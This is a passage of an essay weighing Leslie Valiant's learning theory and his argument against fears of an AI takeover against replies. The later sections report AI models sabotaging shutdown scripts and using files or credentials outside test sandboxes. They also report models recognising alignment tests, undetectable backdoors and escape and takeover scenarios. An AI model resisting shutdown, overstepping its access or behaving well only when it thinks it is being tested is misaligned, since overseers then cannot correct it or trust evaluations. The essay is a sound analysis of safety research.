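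Eran Malach proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) that even a very simple next-token predictor, one that only adds up weighted evidence, can learn to compute anything a Turing machine can compute efficiently, provided its training examples include suitable intermediate steps.

Parity rules show how much intermediate steps help. Evolution cannot reach these rules in Valiant's model, and neural networks struggle with them too, as Valiant notes in his 2026 paper, because their training time grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. If a rule depends on 20 particular features out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets. But if each example also shows whether the running tally is odd or even after each relevant feature, the learner only has to find which of the 100 features changed the tally at each step, and it can try them one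 at a time.

Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025) put this kind of reasoning into PAC terms in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They take a single next-token rule f from a class F, apply it T times to a prompt, and treat the last token as the answer. Each f produces exactly one mapping from prompts to answers, so there are at most |F| mappings to choose among, however long the chains are. If F is finite and contains the true rule, the bound for the forager's plants applies unchanged, with |F| in place of |H|. This bound covers the final answer directly, whereas a 1% error rate at each of a hundred steps would guarantee nothing about that answer.

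If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any rule in F, ln|F| is at most about 693. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 14,000 examples suffice, whether the reasoning takes ten steps or ten million. But Joshi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, finding the rule from final answers alone can be infeasible in cases where seeing the steps makes it easy.

So there is at least some theory for chains of text, and Valiant's statement that no analogue of his guarantees exists is a little too strong, but it is mostly right about the systems people use. The 5% is an average over prompts like those in training, while Valiant cares most about reasoning in situations unlike anything the learner has seen. Reinforcement learning also often rewards only the final answer, so the model has to find useful steps itself, whereas in the theory's easy case somebody supplies them.

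### Evidence from mathematics

When Valiant told Carroll that nobody had proved these models could reason, there was little evidence that they could. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By November 2026, AI systems were settling famous open questions, including Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP.

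Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of about e raised to the power (log n)^(4/3) on the size of any circuit that computes the permanent of an n × n table. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs seem to combine an intricate way of shortening a computation with diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. Neither used Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that had directly targeted a closely related question.

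Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, which matters for Valiant's worry about reliability. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. If each line were a learned step and the only guarantee came from adding up error rates, 95% confidence in the whole proof would require fewer than three errors per billion lines, but the proof is trustworthy because Lean checked it. The abstract of a talk Valiant gave in May, in ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers*, makes an exception for such cases, where people can catch a model's errors because they have another means of verification.

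A checker can only reject bad proofs, though, so the models still had to produce long, coherent chains of argument. This is strong evidence that they have the ability in pillar C, at least in mathematics.

People can do the checking instead. On the day the two companies released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that joins every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. According to Aaronson, finding such a method had been a huge open problem for decades. The three researchers write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human intervention, and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

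Much everyday work is not checked the way the proofs are. Valiant argues in his abstract that, without precautions, models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, often enough to raise doubts about their output in general. The published proofs do not resolve those doubts, because they passed checking and the failed attempts do not appear beside them. The proofs are evidence of what models can do, but not of how often a model makes mistakes when it summarizes a contract.

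### An outdated description and a half-right forecast

The description of AI as having only pillar A is out of date, and by Valiant's own standard it was poorly supported even in 2024. He defines each pillar by what a learner achieves and leaves open how the learner achieves it. Yet when he spoke to Carroll and Kawasaki, he inferred what a model can do from what companies train it to do. The same reasoning would count against human educability, since in his own account evolution is a learner whose only feedback is survival, and it produced a species that can follow thirty lectures on quantum mechanics.

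His forecast has held up better. Developers did combine learning with reasoning, and the most striking results came in a limited domain, as he expected. But they did not need many boxes trained on different data, because one large network that reads its own earlier output can do most of what those boxes would have done. He had also told Carroll that classical logic combines badly with machine learning because it tolerates errors so poorly, and that reasoning would have to become more tolerant. In the proofs of November 2026, this strictness was useful because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can then try another.

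### An educability test for machines

Valiant's proposed test scores only what someone learns while taking it. This is difficult to measure in a machine, because its training data may already include most published material. Examiners would have to write new material after the training ended, or use something as obscure as the Kalamang language. They would also have to ask the questions before the lesson, so that they could subtract what the model could already answer.

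The lesson could teach one rule only through examples and another only through a written explanation, which would separate pillar A from pillar B as Aycock and colleagues did with the grammar book. A third group of questions would need both rules. If the model applies each rule correctly in 90% of the situations in this third group, it should answer at least 80% of the questions correctly, and a lower score would mean it has trouble with chaining. To test Belief Choice, the lesson could also include false statements from a source that has already been wrong.

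Finally, the examiners would repeat the questions the next day in a new session, where the system could use any notes it had chosen to keep. A system that scored 90% with the lesson in its prompt but 0% the next day would satisfy pillar B in the way Turing's machine does, but it could not combine lessons from different days.

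## Valiant's case against fear of an AI takeover, and the replies

Valiant expects AI to become far more capable, but he does not expect it to take control of human affairs. He based this view on evolution in *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), in a passage quoted in On Memetics' *Memes and the "machines only do what you tell them to" fallacy* (2015). Living things are good at surviving because selection has favored survival for billions of years, and he saw no reason for anyone to put robots through the same selection. He compared intelligent robots to domesticated animals, which people hardly fear, and predicted that robots "will not resist being switched off" unless someone gives them equally extreme survival training.

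Three years later, when Quanta Magazine asked him about superintelligence, he compared AI to explosives. People understand the physics of explosives well enough to prevent most unintended damage, and he thought they would understand machine intelligence equally well.

*The Importance of Being Educable* has a section headed "No Technological Singularity", and Valiant told Carroll that arguments for a singularity, in which machines become superintelligent and take over, usually rest on "some sort of mysticism". By 2024 he was comparing AI to chemistry, which people understand only in part, and to new drugs, instead of to explosives. An engineer can calculate the force of a blast beforehand, but a drug company has to run a trial, and Valiant granted that trials sometimes miss problems. The drug comparison is a more accurate description of how companies handle AI, but it is less reassuring about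 safety.

His argument has three premises:

1. Machine abilities such as learning, reasoning and taking instruction are processes that science can define.
2. People who understand such processes can take adequate precautions.
3. Machines gain control only if people give it to them.

If all three are true, ordinary caution is enough to prevent a takeover. Valiant still considers AI dangerous, but he denies that it is different in kind from other dangerous technologies. He told Quanta that a system that learns from its environment may do harmful things nobody foresaw, and he warned Carroll about relying on average accuracy in a single safety-critical case. He told Kawasaki that accidents and misuse are real dangers, as they are with nuclear weapons.

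The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They also discuss practical controls, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also sides with Valiant, and called superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). But he spends much of the interview on the youth and motives of the people warning about AI, which have no bearing on whether they are right.

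### Would a machine resist being switched off?

On Memetics, one of the few replies to Valiant by name, calls his remark about the off switch naive because survival helps with almost any goal, so nobody needs to program it in. Suppose a robot earns one point for finishing a task, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. It can expect 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch. A robot that simply maximizes points will therefore disable the switch, even without any training in survival. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), using the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

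Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the script, even when instructed not to interfere, and in one setting the rate reached 97%. Valiant's prediction was therefore wrong, at least for these models, which are now old. The experiment doesn't show that any of them valued its own existence, but a model whose only goal was to finish the problems would behave the same way, as On Memetics had argued.

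Russell also worked on a remedy. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, describes a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. For example, it might believe that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. If it acts at once, the average result is +2 points. If it proposes the plan first, and the owner knows which case is true and can switch the robot off, the average is +6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot is certain the plan is good, or if the owner makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, which brings the average back to +2.

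Valiant could welcome this result, since it gives precise conditions under which a machine will accept correction. But it applies to machines designed that way, and nobody has shown that training a language model produces such a machine.

### Understanding the learner without understanding what it learned

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), raises an objection that applies directly to the second premise, though he is answering the general argument rather than Valiant. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI is grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, its programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote. The engineers who train a neural network write the training procedure but not the behavior it produces.

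Valiant's own work partly supports Soares. Valiant treats evolution as a learning process, and a biologist can understand mutation and selection without being able to predict what a particular animal will do. In his 2026 paper, Valiant also points out that many properties of programs, including whether a program ever stops, are not computable, so a reader may understand every line of a program and still not know what it will do.

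Cryptography provides a more worrying example. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer could hide a secret behavior in a model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester without the key cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the behavior, even if the tester knows exactly how learning works. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, though, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training hides anything so well.

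A more common problem is that conditions change. A PAC guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. If a model fails in 1% of tests, and the situations it handles badly are 20 times as common in use, it will fail 20% of the time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, describes a similar difficulty in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behavior only in narrow contexts.

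Valiant can reply that chemists took useful precautions long before they understood chemistry completely. He can also point to Robust Logic, which would make a model's reasoning more dependable. But its guarantee covers only whether the system's conclusions are true, not what the system does with them, so more accurate reasoning would not make a system with harmful aims safer.

Valiant's own doubts about the content of language models' writing also weaken his case. An AI agent acts by producing text, including commands to other programs, so if people have no principled reason to trust that text, they have no principled reason to trust the agent's actions.

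### Drug trials and AI tests

Some evidence supports the comparison with drug trials. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Drug trials are likewise meant to catch problems before release, but a drug company has to satisfy a regulator, whereas OpenAI was applying its own standards.

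Tests also suggest that developers can correct faults once they find them. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed testing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still a high rate for a widely used system. If the scenarios were independent, a model with that rate would have about a 96% chance of breaking the rules at least once in 100 scenarios.

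Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can notice that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Some of the improvement in the sandbox could therefore come from the model recognizing the test. Anthropic itself says that such suspicions make real-world behavior harder to predict.

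Suppose examiners run 1,000 tests and see no bad behavior. If the tests resemble ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behavior is below 0.3%. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000 cases, only the other 40 are informative. With 40 clean results, the examiners can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. A model may suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have anyway, so this calculation shows how misleading the tests could be, without showing that they are.

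Volkswagen's diesel cars presented the same problem. Their software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions while the tests lasted, which researchers exposed by measuring emissions on the road. AI companies can likewise monitor models in actual use. They can also examine a model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This is the sort of precaution Valiant has in mind, and it came from understanding the particular model as well as the general theory of learning.

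Such work takes time, and AI, unlike a drug, changes while scientists study it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, if understanding a model's faults takes 14 months, the newest models will by then be handling tasks four times as long.

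Some arguments for a singularity don't rest on mysticism. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. That may never happen, but Good was describing a process, and Valiant can't easily rule it out. He told Carroll that Turing had good scientific reasons for thinking that machines can do whatever humans do, which would include designing machines. However, Kwa and colleagues found a trend of roughly steady growth, which is far from a runaway process.

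### How machines could gain control

Valiant told Kawasaki that it would be "absurd" to give a machine control without being sure what it would do. He separates control from other capabilities, so a very capable machine need not have any power. His advice is sensible, but people can follow it only if they know how much control they are giving away. People routinely give AI agents access to email, code and the web because the agents are useless without it, and each kind of access lets an agent do more than anyone intends.

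OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a security expert said that outsiders didn't know whether the companies' accounts were complete, although both companies had consulted outside security firms. A company has a reason to keep its sandbox's design secret, but then fewer people look for flaws in it. Valiant says that we understand AI well enough to be cautious, but a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

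Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, worries about machines taking control deliberately. He told the World Economic Forum that AI systems might hack other computers and copy themselves onto them, or blackmail an engineer who was about to replace them. Like Soares, he is answering the general argument, not Valiant. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". He has proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. This is close to Valiant's advice because it separates capability from control. The proposal doesn't help much if companies keep building agents. By November, Bengio was warning in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that society was not ready for what was coming.

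In a passage in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell observes that chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. Chimpanzees never gave humans control, and humans didn't need a definition of intelligence to get it. Valiant's comparison of AI to domesticated animals offers little comfort for the same reason, since it assumes that people will remain the owners. Valiant does have an answer, which is that chimpanzees didn't design humans and couldn't test them before release, but its strength depends on how good the tests are.

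People may also simply hand control to AI. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that, in a talk at Harvard, Soares imagined scientists breeding highly intelligent razor crabs and planning to put them in charge of Facebook accounts, robots, factories and weapons. Many companies have roughly the same plan for AI. Valiant himself told Carroll to expect a "mixed economy" of people and machines, with computers in every part of life. In CGTN's *Turing Award recipient Leslie Valiant's advice for the AI era* (2024), he said that the future of jobs depends on human decisions.

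Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why those decisions might go badly even if each one makes sense. A firm that has a person approve every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, and that reason weakens as machines replace workers. In this scenario people give control away themselves, so Valiant's third premise is true but offers no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to keep people in charge. Their reply is plausible while mistakes are frequent and visible, but less convincing for systems that rarely fail, because people will stop checking them.

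### Bad teaching and human gullibility

Valiant is more worried about what machines will learn from people than about a takeover. He told Carroll that educable machines would bring "great dangers", because somebody has to choose what to teach them, and it is easy to teach machines or humans to do things nobody should want. He told Kawasaki that nobody knows which beliefs are best to instill in machines or humans.

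Machines might also pick up habits that nobody chose to teach them. *On Memetics* argued against Valiant that ideas undergo selection much as genes do, and that the same is likely true of intelligent machines. A habit that machines readily copy from one another could then spread even if it served no one's purposes. In Valiant's terms, machines that learn from each other would need a good Belief Choice policy.

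When Kawasaki asked whether humanity or AI was the greater threat to human survival, Valiant answered, "Mankind." He worries mainly because people absorb beliefs far more easily than they can check them. He told Carroll that deepfakes are only part of the problem, since older methods also fooled people, and that society has to address the underlying human weakness. In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, Valiant writes that individuals need to be "hardened" against people who manufacture information to influence them.

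Valiant is probably right that human gullibility is older than AI, but AI can exploit it more easily. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion tended to make the models' claims less accurate. An AI system could therefore also gain control by exploiting human gullibility.
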